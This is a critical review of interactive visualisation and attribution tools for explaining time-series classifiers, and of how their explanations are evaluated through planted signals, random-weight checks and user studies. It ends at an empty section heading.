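TSViz displays one series at a time, so an analyst who has looked at three of the 60,000 anomaly sequences can't tell whether they are typical. *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) presents DAVOTS, a tool that instead gives every series a single row of pixels, one per value. From left to right, a row contains the series, the activations of one chosen layer and the attributions, each followed by a histogram of its values. The predicted class probabilities come last.

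The tool shows values by colour instead of height. The series and the attributions have different colours for high and low values, while ReLU activations run from white to dark because they can't be negative. For the engine recordings in FordA, a series and its attributions alone are 1,000 pixels wide. Showing all 1,320 test series would take 1,320 rows, more than the 1,080 on a common monitor, and the tool starts with 100.

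DAVOTS orders the rows by hierarchical clustering, because in a random order they would look like noise. The user chooses whether to cluster the series, the activations or the attributions, and picks one of three distances: Euclidean distance, Euclidean distance after dividing each series by its maximum, or correlation. Unlike DTW, none of these allows for shifts in time. For example, the series 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0, −1, 0, 1 are the same wave half a period apart, but their correlation is −1, the lowest possible. Two recordings of the same engine noise could therefore end up at opposite ends of the display.

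Schlegel and Keim explored a convolutional network trained on FordA and report three findings, which they call preliminary:

- With rows ordered by attributions, similar patterns appeared in the attributions and in the series.
- With rows ordered by the series themselves, the patterns in the series became clearer, but those in the attributions mostly disappeared.
- With rows ordered by activations, some groups showed patterns in the series, while others looked like noise.

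They conclude from the first finding that clustering attributions reveals which stretches of the series matter for classification. Another explanation is that some attribution methods, such as gradient times input, multiply by the series itself. Their scores then follow its peaks and troughs, so series with similar attributions will tend to look alike regardless of what the network has learned. Repeating the display with an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the pattern comes from the attribution method.

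DAVOTS offers little interaction beyond changing the order and selecting a range of rows. Hovering over a row shows the series number, which the user can look up in another program. Schlegel and Keim reposted the paper in 2024 with almost the same text and the same three findings.

### A dataset as a scatter plot

A scatter plot saves more space by reducing each series to a dot. The workflow in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* uses scatter plots as its entry point. Before the user sees anything, the software computes attributions for the whole dataset with up to nine methods. It ranks the methods by how much altering the time steps they score highest changes the network's performance. It then projects the results to two dimensions, placing each series on a plane so that similar series should lie close together.

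The user sees a matrix of scatter plots. The columns show the raw series, five transformed versions (including the frequency spectrum), the activations of the last layer before the softmax, and the attributions from each method. Each row uses one of eight projection techniques. These include principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the two directions in which the data vary most, and t-SNE and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which try to keep neighbouring points together. The dots can be coloured by true class, predicted class, or whether and how the prediction was wrong.

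With all options switched on, the matrix has 8 × 16 = 128 plots. To make it readable, the software scores each plot and hides or shrinks those with low scores. Plots score higher when their clusters are compact and far apart, and separation by predicted class counts more than separation by true class.

This selection can make the network look more orderly than it is, because a user who sees only the best of 128 plots will usually see well-separated clusters. Attributions can also form separate clusters merely because the software explains a different output for each predicted class. Suppose a linear classifier scores a series *x* as *w* · *x* for "normal" and −*w* · *x* for "abnormal", where *w* contains its weights. If the software takes the gradient of the predicted class's score, every series predicted "normal" has the attributions *w* and every series predicted "abnormal" has −*w*. The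 plot then shows two perfectly separated clusters, although the classifier performs the same calculation on every series.

The first of the paper's three use cases applies these plots to a small FordA network with 89.31% test accuracy. The classes overlapped heavily in the raw series and somewhat less in the frequency spectra, but separated fairly well in the activations and attributions. Two signal-processing engineers who looked at the plots suspected that the network had not learned anything like a frequency transformation. The plots are weak evidence for that, because a scatter plot reduces the hundreds of values in each spectrum to two.

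### What a projection distorts

No method can preserve all distances in a two-dimensional plot. For example, 501 series of 500 time steps can all be equally far apart, but at most three points on a plane can be. Any plot of such series therefore draws some pairs too close together or too far apart.

PCA can lose the information that the network uses. Suppose two activations vary between 0 and 100 and a third is either 0 or 1. If the next layer multiplies the third by 1,000 and ignores the others, the prediction depends entirely on the third. PCA would keep the first two because they vary more, and the classes would look mixed. t-SNE and UMAP may avoid this error, but the gaps between their clusters are as hard to interpret as those in the maps of kernels. Comparing several techniques, as the workflow does, can reveal a cluster that only one of them produces, but it can't reveal information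 that all of them lose.

The projection may even come from a different network than the one that makes the predictions. In *Visualising Deep Network's Time-Series Representations*, Leporowski and Iosifidis (2021) remove a classifier's last layer and pass the 60 activations that remain for each series to a second network, trained with the t-SNE objective, which computes the series' position in the plot. Unlike ordinary t-SNE, this network can place a new series without redrawing the whole plot.

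While the classifier's weights stay frozen, the dots represent the input to its last layer. Leporowski and Iosifidis then train both networks together, which can produce more descriptive plots, but they point out that these plots no longer correspond to the activations the original classifier used. The frozen version is therefore the right one for inspecting a finished network, even if its clusters look worse.

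Their data come from stock-market orders for five Finnish companies, with 254,651 series for training and 139,290 for testing. The task is to predict whether the price will fall, stay stable or rise. They compared four types of network, one of them convolutional, and observed that the quality of the plots can indicate how well a network classifies. Test accuracy measures that more directly, so the plot is more useful for finding which series the network confuses. Overlap makes this harder, because a plot of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels has room for only about 111,000 separate dots of 3 × 3 pixels, fewer than the number of test series.

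### Editing one series

In the FordA workflow, selecting a dot opens its series as a line over a background coloured by attribution. The user can drag individual readings up or down, and the software smooths the neighbouring readings to avoid an unnatural jump. For longer stretches, the user marks a region and replaces it with its average, its moving average, its inverse or the matching part of a series generated by activation maximisation. The network then classifies the edited series. The software can also repeat the prediction with some of the network's units randomly switched off and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

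The two engineers tried this on a series that the network had classified as abnormal. Three attribution methods gave it different sets of scores. Changing a few high-scoring readings did not change the prediction. When the engineers lowered a whole stretch around one of these readings, to make it more like the series that activation maximisation produced, the prediction became "normal". They suspected that lower values lead the network to predict "normal". Lowering the same stretch in a few dozen other abnormal series would have tested this, but the paper describes only this one edit. It also reports that changing single readings changed this network's prediction in many other cases, so the engineers' example may not be typical.

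The user can request a counterfactual from an algorithm called Native Guide instead of editing the series by hand. The algorithm finds a similar series of the other class in the dataset and replaces parts of the original with parts of that series until the prediction changes. Because the new parts come from a real recording, each is realistic on its own, but the curve can jump where two parts meet.

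The software can also project an edited series back into the scatter plots, and the second use case uses this to find a decision boundary. The researchers selected one misclassified and one correctly classified series, both classified with high confidence. Native Guide had to change a large part of the misclassified series, and the network's confidence in the new class was still not very high. A slight change to the correctly classified series was enough to make the network confidently predict the wrong class. Both edited series crossed the gap between the clusters in the plots of activations and attributions but hardly moved in the plot of the raw series.

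The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that the decision boundary runs between the clusters. But the activation plot could hardly have shown anything else, since those activations feed directly into the softmax and must change if the prediction does. Edits that leave the prediction unchanged would be a harder test, because if some of them also crossed the gap, the gap would not be the boundary.

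In the third use case, the researchers investigated why the network misclassified one series. They edited the series until the prediction changed, then tested the same edit on a larger network (its accuracy is given as 92.11% in one place and 92.82% in another). The larger network changed its prediction only after they edited other parts of the series. They conclude that it had learned something different and more robust. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion because they had adjusted the first edit by trial and error until it worked on the smaller network. An edit developed on the larger network might equally have failed on the smaller one. Developing edits on each network and testing them on the other, over many series, would remove this bias.

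Editing is easier when a series is short. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of a single day, such as the electricity demand of Italian households or the number of pedestrians on a street corner. Its tool draws a typical series of one class in pink and the changes that would turn it into the other class as a dotted blue line. As the user drags a reading, a bar shows the network's confidence, the line changes colour when the predicted class changes, and a new counterfactual appears.

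The software chooses the typical series by grouping the dataset and taking the real series at the centre of each group. Håvardstun and colleagues describe the tool as independent of the type of model, but concede that Native Guide needs class activation maps, which limits the networks it can explain. Håvardstun developed a related demonstration, the University of Bergen's *Inside the Signal*, which anyone can try online.

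A clear display can also explain a poor model. One of their networks classifies days as weekdays or weekends from the power demand at an electric-car charging station, with 57% accuracy. The classes contain 269 and 96 days, so always choosing the larger class would be right about 74% of the time. A user who edits series and watches the colour change may well learn a correct rule for how this network classifies days, but little about when people charge their cars.

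### Dragging a dot instead of a curve

*Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series* (Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim, 2024) reverses the connection between the scatter plot and the line plot. The user drags a dot to a new position, and the software constructs a series for that position. The screen shows three UMAP plots, for series, activations and attributions, above line plots of the selected series. In the series plot, the software estimates the new series directly with UMAP's inverse projection.

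In the activation plot, the inverse projection yields only a set of activations. The software then adjusts an input in gradient steps until the network produces roughly those activations. This is inverse optimisation with a whole layer as its target. For the attribution plot, the software must also recompute the attributions after every step, which can be slow.

The background of each plot shows the network's predictions. For each position in a grid, the software constructs a series, classifies it with the network and colours the position by the predicted class. Each position therefore shows the prediction for only one of the many series that could be projected there. Suppose a projection keeps the first two of three readings, and the inverse used to construct each series always sets the third to 0. If the prediction depends only on the third reading, the whole background has one colour,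 although the dataset may contain both classes.

The researchers tried the tool on ECG5000, a set of 5,000 heartbeats with 140 readings each. The 500 training heartbeats fall into five classes of 292, 177, 19, 10 and 2. Their network reached 90.6% accuracy on the training set, and two colours dominated the attribution map, which the researchers link to the class imbalance. The class sizes support this explanation, since a classifier that recognised the two largest classes perfectly and never predicted the other three would reach 93.8%.

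Dragging worked best in the plot of the series, where it produced plausible heartbeats. For the rare classes, dragging in the activation plot often produced series that the network misclassified. The user sometimes had to drag a dot well past the border before the prediction changed, perhaps because the gradient steps had got stuck. Meanwhile, the matching dots in the attribution plot jumped to areas with few real heartbeats.

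Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that series near the edge of a UMAP plot are likely to be implausible and that UMAP gives different results from run to run. They also found clear borders hard to see because the software mixes the five class colours in proportion to the predicted probabilities. A simple check on any dragged dot would be to project the constructed series again and measure how far it lands from where the user put the dot.

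### Choosing an attribution method

The engineers saw three attribution methods disagree about one series, and the workflow handles such conflicts by ranking the methods. *XAIVIER the Savior* (Šimić, Partl and Sabol, 2023) presents XAIVIER, a web application whose central feature is this ranking. The user loads a dataset and a network and sees a list of series with coloured backgrounds. One click in a table of correct and incorrect predictions filters the list, for example to show only false alarms. XAIVIER preselects its recommended attribution method from the 11 available, and the user can place a second method below it for comparison.

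To rank the methods, the software overwrites the time steps that a method scores highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the prediction changes. It then repeats this from the lowest scores upwards. With a good method, the prediction changes quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. One metric measures how consistently the two runs differ across the dataset, another measures the size of the difference, and their sum lies between −2 and 2. A method with a sum near 0 can't separate relevant from irrelevant steps, while one with a strongly negative sum reliably ranks them in the wrong order.

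Šimić and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to think aloud while completing five tasks. Both correctly identified the feature that the network used to recognise abnormal series. Both had read the instructions but still misread the scale. They assumed that the method with the lowest score was the worst, but the worst method was the one with the score nearest 0.

One expert trusted the recommendations because the highly ranked methods gave clear and similar pictures, while the others looked noisy. Neither clarity nor similarity is a strong reason for trust. Methods can agree because they perform similar calculations. In the worked example, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a series of 0s gave identical scores, but occlusion with 0 gave different ones. The recommendations are also based on results for a whole dataset, so the top method may still be a poor choice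 for the one series the analyst wants to understand.

### Networks built to display their patterns

All of these tools try to explain a network after training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SigTime*, instead train a classifier whose patterns are readable from the start. It uses shapelets, short curves that distinguish the classes. For a shapelet *S* and a series *T*, it computes

distance(*S*, *T*) = smallest distance between *S* and any stretch of *T* of the same length

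For the shapelet 2, 5 and the series 2, 2, 5, 2, the distances to the three stretches are 3, 0 and about 4.2, so the result is the smallest, 0. A plotted shapelet is therefore a true template, unlike a plotted kernel.

The initial shapelets come from segments between visually prominent points in real time series. Training then uses gradient steps to adjust both their values and the weights of a Transformer, a type of network that relates positions in a sequence to each other. For each overlapping window, the Transformer receives the shapelet distances and statistics such as the median.

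An analyst can see exactly which curves the classifier compares with the data, without having to find or average the stretches that trigger a filter. The analyst still cannot see how the Transformer combines the distances or how much it relies on the statistics instead. Replacing the shapelet distances with their averages and measuring the loss of accuracy would show whether the displayed curves matter. The design also does not help interpret an existing convolutional network, which the analyst would have to replace.

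### What the systems need and how researchers evaluated them

| System | Access to the model | Data in the demonstrations | Main views | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSViz | Gradients and activation maps | Internet traffic; 60,000 anomaly sequences of 50 steps | Filters, groups, optimised inputs, adversarial examples | Removal of filters; no users |
| DAVOTS | Activations and attributions | FordA, 500 steps per series | Rows of pixels | Exploration by the researchers |
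| FordA workflow | Activations, predictions and, for most attribution methods, gradients | FordA, 4,921 series of 500 steps | Scatter plots, series editor, counterfactuals | Three use cases; feedback from two engineers |
| ECG5000 tool | Activations and gradients | 5,000 heartbeats of 140 steps | Maps of predictions, line plots | Use cases by the researchers |
| Håvardstun tool | Predictions and class activation maps | Three datasets of 363 to 1,096 days | Typical series, counterfactuals, series editor | Test with 65 participants |
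| XAIVIER | Gradients for most methods; PyTorch models only | Series with one variable | List of series, comparison of attribution methods | Two experts thinking aloud |
| Leporowski and Iosifidis | Activations of one hidden layer | 393,941 series from stock-market orders | Scatter plot | Comparison of four types of network |
| SigTime | Its own classifier | Eight public datasets and one clinical dataset | Shapelets | Accuracy; two usage scenarios with experts |

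Schlegel and colleagues write in their abstract that the ECG5000 tool significantly improves user understanding, but support this only with use cases. The two engineers and two experts could identify confusing controls, which small studies do well, but four people are too few to show that a tool leads to correct conclusions. Håvardstun and colleagues are the only ones in the table who measured how well users could predict a network's answers.

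Most of these displays, with the exception of TSViz, handle only one variable per series. Leporowski and Iosifidis use 40 variables but display only dots. *XMTC* (2025) offers interactive views of several variables in recordings of hand movements, but for an interval-based classifier rather than a convolutional network.

### A false alarm, step by step

An invented example shows how an analyst could combine the views. A convolutional network monitors a pump through a vibration sensor and gives one window of 200 readings a 97% probability of a fault, but a technician finds nothing wrong. The window contains four readings of 0 near the start, where the sensor restarted, and a burst of strong vibration in the middle.

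| View | Hypothesis | What would count against it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scatter plot of activations, coloured by type of error | The alarm belongs to a group of similar errors | Few false alarms among its nearest neighbours | 9 of the 10 nearest series are false alarms |
| 2. Attributions from two methods | The network responded to the burst | Low scores for the burst from both methods | The methods disagree |
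| 3. Series editor | The burst caused the alarm | The alarm remains after smoothing the burst | Probability falls only to 95% |
| 4. Series editor | The drop caused the alarm | The alarm remains after filling in the drop | Probability falls to 8% |
| 5. Series editor, healthy windows | A drop is enough to cause an alarm | Few alarms after adding a drop | 46 of 50 windows become alarms |
| 6. Filter view | One filter is responsible | The alarm remains after removing that filter | Probability falls only to 91% |

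In the first step, the analyst should find the nearest neighbours from the full list of activations, because the plot may not place them close together. The second step can help the analyst choose where to edit, but it isn't conclusive on its own, because low scores may only mean that small changes have no effect. The edits in the third and fourth steps refute one explanation and support another. The analyst also replaces four readings elsewhere in the window to check that the network wasn't just reacting to the series being altered, and the probability stays above 95%.

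The fifth step looks beyond the original window to check whether drops trigger alarms in general. Without it, the analyst would know only that this alarm depended on the drop. In the sixth step, the group view shows two more filters with similar activation maps, and removing all three lowers the probability to 15%, so no single filter is responsible for the alarm.

None of the systems in the table supports the whole investigation. TSViz has the filter view but no scatter plot of the dataset and no editor, while the FordA workflow has those two but no filter view. The analyst would have to run the test in the last step in separate code, because the percentile control in TSViz hides filters from the user without removing them from the network.

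Šimić and colleagues describe a similar invented case, in which a network for semiconductor production relies on a spike at the end of every abnormal series. Their fictional data scientist cuts off the last few time steps, retrains the network and checks it on the customer's data. This wouldn't work for the pump, because a sensor can restart at any point in a window. The analyst could instead add healthy windows with restarts to the training data. The new test data should include real faults that occur during a restart, since the retrained network might have learned to treat every window with a drop as healthy.

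## Testing whether inspection shows what a network uses

In the pump example, we know the network relied on the drop because we invented the example that way. Nobody has such an answer for a real network, so it is hard to tell a correct explanation from one that merely looks plausible. Researchers address this problem by planting a signal in artificial data, comparing trained networks with untrained ones, testing what people learn from a display, or changing the network's internals.

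### Series with a planted signal

In an artificial dataset, the experimenter decides which values differ between the classes, and a good attribution method should give those values the highest scores. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 such datasets. Each series has 50 input channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. In most datasets, a block of these values is raised by 1 for one class and lowered by 1 for the other. The block is in the middle of every series in some datasets, and its position varies in others. In the datasets that imitate anomalies, it covers less than 5% of the values.

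The researchers trained several kinds of network, including a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which is a convolutional network for long sequences. They then applied ten attribution methods to networks with over 95% accuracy. Most methods found the right time steps but not the right channels. If a time step contained any planted values, nearly all 50 channels at that step received high scores. No method was clearly best, and many results were close to those of a random ranking.

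This matters for the TSViz anomaly detector, where an analyst wants to know whether a spike was in the torque or the temperature. The plain gradient can easily fail to show this. Suppose a filter adds the torque and the temperature at one time step. If the torque is 5 and the temperature is 0, the ReLU outputs 5 and the gradient is 1 for both channels, although only the torque contributed. This example can't fully explain the problem, because integrated gradients takes the size of the input into account and had the same problem. Ismail and colleagues don't establish the exact mechanism, but they got accurate maps from the TCN when they reshaped the data into a series with a single channel.

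Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately. The software sets all channels at one time step to 0, recomputes the attributions and adds up how much they changed. If the total exceeds a threshold, it repeats the procedure for each channel at that step. The final score is the product of the two totals. With 50 steps and 50 channels, this takes up to 2,550 extra attribution maps per series.

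The table shows results for the TCN. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, and Deep SHAP compares the network's activations with those for a set of baseline inputs. Agreement combines a method's precision (the share of its highlighting that falls on the planted signal) with its recall (the share of the planted signal that it highlights). The accuracy columns show the area under the accuracy curve as the software overwrites more and more of the highest-scoring values, so a lower number means accuracy drops faster.

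| Method | Agreement, fixed block | Accuracy area, fixed block | Agreement, moving block | Accuracy area, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

Rescaling improved both measures, but the measures can conflict, as they did among the other three methods. Of those three, SmoothGrad produced the fastest drop in accuracy for the fixed block but agreed least with the planted values. Across their experiments, Ismail and colleagues found that the methods with the steepest drops usually had the lowest precision and recall.

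### Scores that depend on the class

Baer, Grau and colleagues studied this conflict on simpler data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). Each series has one channel and 150 steps of random noise, with a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend added at a random position. In each dataset, the two classes contain the same shape and differ only in its height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps). They trained two convolutional classifiers, a ResNet and InceptionTime, on the eight resulting datasets.

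They evaluated three attribution methods with two scores. The first measures agreement with the planted window, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second, the degradation score, can be computed without a planted signal. Like the XAIVIER ranking, it compares overwriting the highest-scoring steps with overwriting the lowest-scoring ones. It is positive if overwriting the highest-scoring steps lowers the predicted probability more.

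The table shows the ResNet's results for the sine waves of different heights, with overwritten steps set to 0.

| Method | Agreement, low wave | Agreement, high wave | Degradation, low wave | Degradation, high wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |

All three methods explain the high wave better when scored by agreement, but the low wave better when scored by degradation. On the high wave, integrated gradients does slightly worse by degradation than a reversed ranking would. Averaged over methods and networks, agreement scores were better for the class with the higher or longer signal in seven of the eight datasets, while degradation scores were better for the other class in six. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged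 from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class.

Some difference between classes is expected, because a network with two classes needs evidence for only one of them. A normal sequence in the TSViz data contains no spike, so overwriting any of its steps may leave the prediction at "normal". The degradation score is then near 0 however good the attributions are. This doesn't explain the ResNet results, though. Removing part of a high wave should make it look like a low one, yet high waves had the lower degradation scores. Baer and colleagues do not establish the cause.

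An average over the whole dataset hides differences between classes. An earlier paper by the same team, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), found such differences with five attribution methods on four datasets. Overwriting strategies with better average scores often had larger gaps between classes, so the paper proposes penalizing the gap. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) examines how the drop in score varies across individual series. An average drop of 0.4 could mean a drop of 0.4 for every series, or 0.8 for half of them and none for the rest. In the second case, an analyst explaining a single series has a 50% chance of getting a useless map.

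### The planted signal may not be the learned one

A low agreement score doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong, because the network may classify the series without using the whole planted signal. The blocks in the larger datasets of Ismail and colleagues cover more than 35% of the 2,500 values, or at least 875. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the sum of nine planted values has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A network could therefore ignore 99% of the block and still classify almost perfectly. A faithful attribution would highlight only the values the network used, so its recall would be very low.

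The researchers know this, so they overwrite the highlighted values to find out which ones the network needs. Redundancy limits this test too, because unchanged accuracy could mean either that the method highlighted the wrong values or that the remaining values were enough. The accuracy areas of 84 to 95 for the moving block suggest that the TCN had plenty of evidence left for most of the test.

A network can also use only part of a planted level shift. The shift starts and ends with a jump, and a filter such as −1, 1 can find the jumps without responding to anything between them. Baer and colleagues counted the whole window as the correct answer, and they suspect that this mismatch is why agreement was low for level shifts.

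A network can also use evidence outside the planted window. Baer and colleagues standardised all their series before training. If they scaled each series by its own mean and standard deviation, the planted signal also changed the noise around it. A level shift of height 2 over 60 of the 150 steps raises the standard deviation of the series from 1 to 1.4, so scaling shrinks the background noise to 0.71. With a shift of height 1, the noise shrinks only to 0.90. The 90 background readings are enough to tell the two heights apart most of the time, so a network could classify many series without using the shift itself. Attributions that highlighted the background would be correct but would score badly.

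An analyst could test whether a dataset contains predictive evidence outside the planted window by training a second network on series with that window cut out. If the network still beats chance, the benchmark counts some predictive evidence as irrelevant.

### Removing steps creates unnatural series

Tests that overwrite time steps have the same problem as occlusion, because the substitute values can introduce new patterns. In the pump example, setting a few readings to 0 would create the drop that triggers the alarm. The network's response would then reflect its sensitivity to the zeros rather than the importance of the original readings.

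The choice of substitute can even decide which class appears to have the better explanations. For InceptionTime and the rising trends of different heights, Baer and colleagues report these degradation scores for the plain gradient:

| Overwritten steps become | Low trend | High trend |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.256 | 0.112 |
| 0 | 0.207 | 0.426 |

Ismail and colleagues use artificial data with a background generated by a known process. They draw the substitute values from that process, so the altered series look like ordinary ones. This can't be done with sensor recordings because nobody knows their true distribution. Another approach is to remove the high-scoring values from the training data and retrain, but that tests whether the remaining data contain enough information for a new network, not what the original network used.

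A third option is to include series with random gaps in the original training, so that gaps are no longer unusual. However, learning to cope with missing values may lead the network to rely on different evidence. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) also try to solve this problem in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they write that their evaluation avoids retraining, human judgement and the shift in the data that occlusion causes. They also provide an artificial dataset with adjustable difficulty.

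Since every metric has weaknesses, some researchers combine several. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) applies six metrics to nine attribution methods for time series. Combining metrics helps most when they fail for different reasons, whereas two that both set time steps to 0 will make the same mistake in the pump example.

### Networks with random weights

An attribution that explains what a network learned should change when that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a test that, as Ismail and colleagues summarise it, measures how attributions change when the network's weights or the training labels are random. On image networks, some methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same picture with random weights as with trained ones. These pictures followed the edges in the photograph,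 which people easily mistook for evidence of what the network had learned.

The same thing can happen with a series. Suppose random numbers replace the learned weights in the worked example, making the kernel 0.8, −0.3 and the dense weights −1.1, 0.4 and 0.9. For the series 2, 2, 5, 2, gradient times input gives −1.76, 1.30, 3.00 and −0.54. The spike still scores highest, although this network has learned nothing, because the method multiplies each gradient by a reading and the spike is the largest reading. But the saliency map changes from 0, 2, 2, 0 to 0.88, 0.65, 0.60, 0.27 and no longer singles out the spike.

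Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a method's output can depend strongly on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. Judging a failure also requires many series, because a random network may respond to a spike by chance.

Random weights are an even more serious problem for displays of kernels. Dempster, Petitjean and Webb (2020) built *ROCKET*, a classifier that draws 10,000 kernels at random and never trains them. It computes two numbers from each kernel's activation map, the maximum and the proportion of positive values, and trains only a linear classifier on the resulting 20,000 numbers. On the standard benchmark datasets, ROCKET was about as accurate as the best classifiers of its time and took far less computation.

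Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network's kernels have learned anything, and neither is a familiar kernel shape. Half of all random kernels of width 2 have one positive and one negative weight, so they look roughly like detectors of rises or falls. Wider kernels are less likely to match a given shape, but a network has many of them. Among 128 kernels of width 8 whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the best match for any given shape will typically have a correlation of about 0.8 with it. Among 10,000 such kernels, the best match will usually have a correlation above 0.95.

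Ali Ismail Fawaz's search for a rise kernel among 128 learned filters had exactly these dimensions, and it measured similarity by DTW, which makes a match even easier to find. His result would be stronger evidence if he had run the same search on the network before training. Zanola and colleagues compared ShallowNet's kernels before and after training and found that they had barely changed from their random starting values.

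Training the kernels probably matters much more in the TSViz anomaly detector, whose first layer has 16, than in ROCKET, which uses 10,000 random ones. So ROCKET doesn't show that learned kernels are useless. One could measure how much training matters by freezing the detector's convolutional layers at their random starting values, training only the dense layer and comparing the accuracy with that of the fully trained detector. If accuracy hardly fell, there would be little point in interpreting the learned kernels.

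Deeper components can also look meaningful without training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few components, called features, from a large set. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. These features may reflect regularities in the input, which pass through both random and trained networks.

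### Tests with people

None of these tests shows whether an analyst draws the right conclusion from a display. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that TSViz makes networks intelligible, but they did not test it with users. Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues then ran a survey for a related system, *TSXplain* (2019), which turns the TSViz saliency map into text. The software finds the input values with the highest saliency and describes them using hand-written rules and statistics of the series. A typical explanation is that torque is the most influential channel and that step 37 is anomalous because it lies in a valley.

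Seven experts and six novices read the explanations for 20 series from the TSViz anomaly data and agreed or disagreed with statements about them. The novices received simpler texts and fewer questions.

| The explanation is | Experts who agreed | Novices who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| Sufficient | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct | 92.8% | 82.5% |
| Meaningful | 89.2% | not asked |
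| Satisfactory | 91.4% | not asked |

Munir and colleagues describe the remainder as shares of participants, such as the 20% of experts who found the explanations insufficient, but 80% of seven experts is not a whole number. The figures fit shares of answers instead, because seven experts each judged 20 series, which gives 140 answers per question, and 134 of 140 is 95.7%. The survey therefore has many answers but only 13 participants, and one very critical or very generous expert of the seven could move a figure by up to 14 percentage points.

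The bigger problem is that participants could see from the plot whether step 37 lay in a valley, but not whether the network had used it. A program that ignored the network and described the largest spike in each series would probably have earned similar ratings. Including that program's descriptions in the survey, unlabeled, would have shown whether participants could distinguish them from descriptions based on the network.

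The system also has an automatic check, which replaces the highlighted values with a straight line between their neighbours and runs the network again. The network recognised 1,511 of the 1,696 anomalous sequences in the test set. Removing the highlighted values changed the prediction to "normal" for 73.0% of the recognised sequences, and removing one more value on either side raised this to 87.3%. Munir and colleagues caution that this doesn't strongly imply causality. The check is still better evidence than the ratings, because its result depends on the network. Again, there is no comparison with removing the largest spike in the series. If that changes as many predictions, the saliency map adds little on this dataset.

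Testing whether people understand a network requires questions with right answers that they can't read off the plot. Håvardstun and colleagues did this by asking 65 participants to predict how a network would classify time series. But the strongest evidence of this kind comes from image networks.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly activate part of a network, then asked them which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants who saw images optimised by activation maximisation were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images did help them. Those who saw real photographs were right 92% of the time.

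In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues gave participants a harder task: predicting which of two patches of a photograph would change the activation more if covered. Participants were right about 60% of the time without any visualisation and about two thirds of the time with optimised images, and real photographs helped about as much. People can apparently learn to recognise what activates a filter and still have only a vague idea of which part of an image is responsible.

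It is uncertain how far this carries over to time series, where people recognise less of what they see. The experiment would be easy to adapt, though. An analyst would see stretches of a series that trigger a filter, then choose which of two new stretches triggers it more. Software can compute the right answer for any pair. In a test closer to practice, half the participants would inspect a network that relies on a sensor glitch, the other half would inspect a sound one, and all would say which kind they had. With 13 participants making one choice each, at least 10 would have to be right for guessing to be an unlikely explanation.

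### The same method in different software

The tests so far assume that a method's name determines what it computes. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in a systematic review, *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*. They found 589 separate projects on GitHub, of which six supported time series and met their other criteria. These six contain 51 explanation methods, 16 of them developed for time series. Only two of the 52 metrics for evaluating explanations were made for time series, and both require a known answer, such as a planted signal.

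The reviewers then trained a convolutional network to recognise right bundle branch block, a disturbance of the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms. It reached 96.98% test accuracy. They explained its predictions with five methods available in more than one framework. Four gave identical results across frameworks. The fifth, integrated gradients, gave different results even though both versions used a baseline of 0 and 50 steps. Over 443 test recordings, the rank correlation between the two versions' scores averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5 for any recording.

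The two versions partly agreed on the most important values. The average overlap between their top 5% was 0.26, measured as the number of shared values divided by the number in either set. This means about 40% of each top group also appeared in the other, compared with 5% for two random selections. A display that coloured only the highest scores would hide much of the disagreement.

In the published example, only one version highlighted the M-shaped pattern by which cardiologists recognise the condition. The network may use a different feature, so this match does not show that the version is correct. A better check is to compare the sum of the scores with the difference in output between the recording and the baseline, since integrated gradients requires the two to match. A version whose sum is not close to this difference has computed something else, perhaps by using another output or altered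 gradients. The review does not report the sums or identify why the versions differ.

Retraining adds another source of variation, since two networks of the same design can rely on different evidence. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2026) point out in *ExplainTS* that most studies train their own networks and compute their explanations from scratch. When a new method looks better, it is hard to tell whether the method or the network made the difference. They therefore publish trained networks with explanations of their predictions, so that others can compare methods on the same network.

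### Intervening on a forecaster's features

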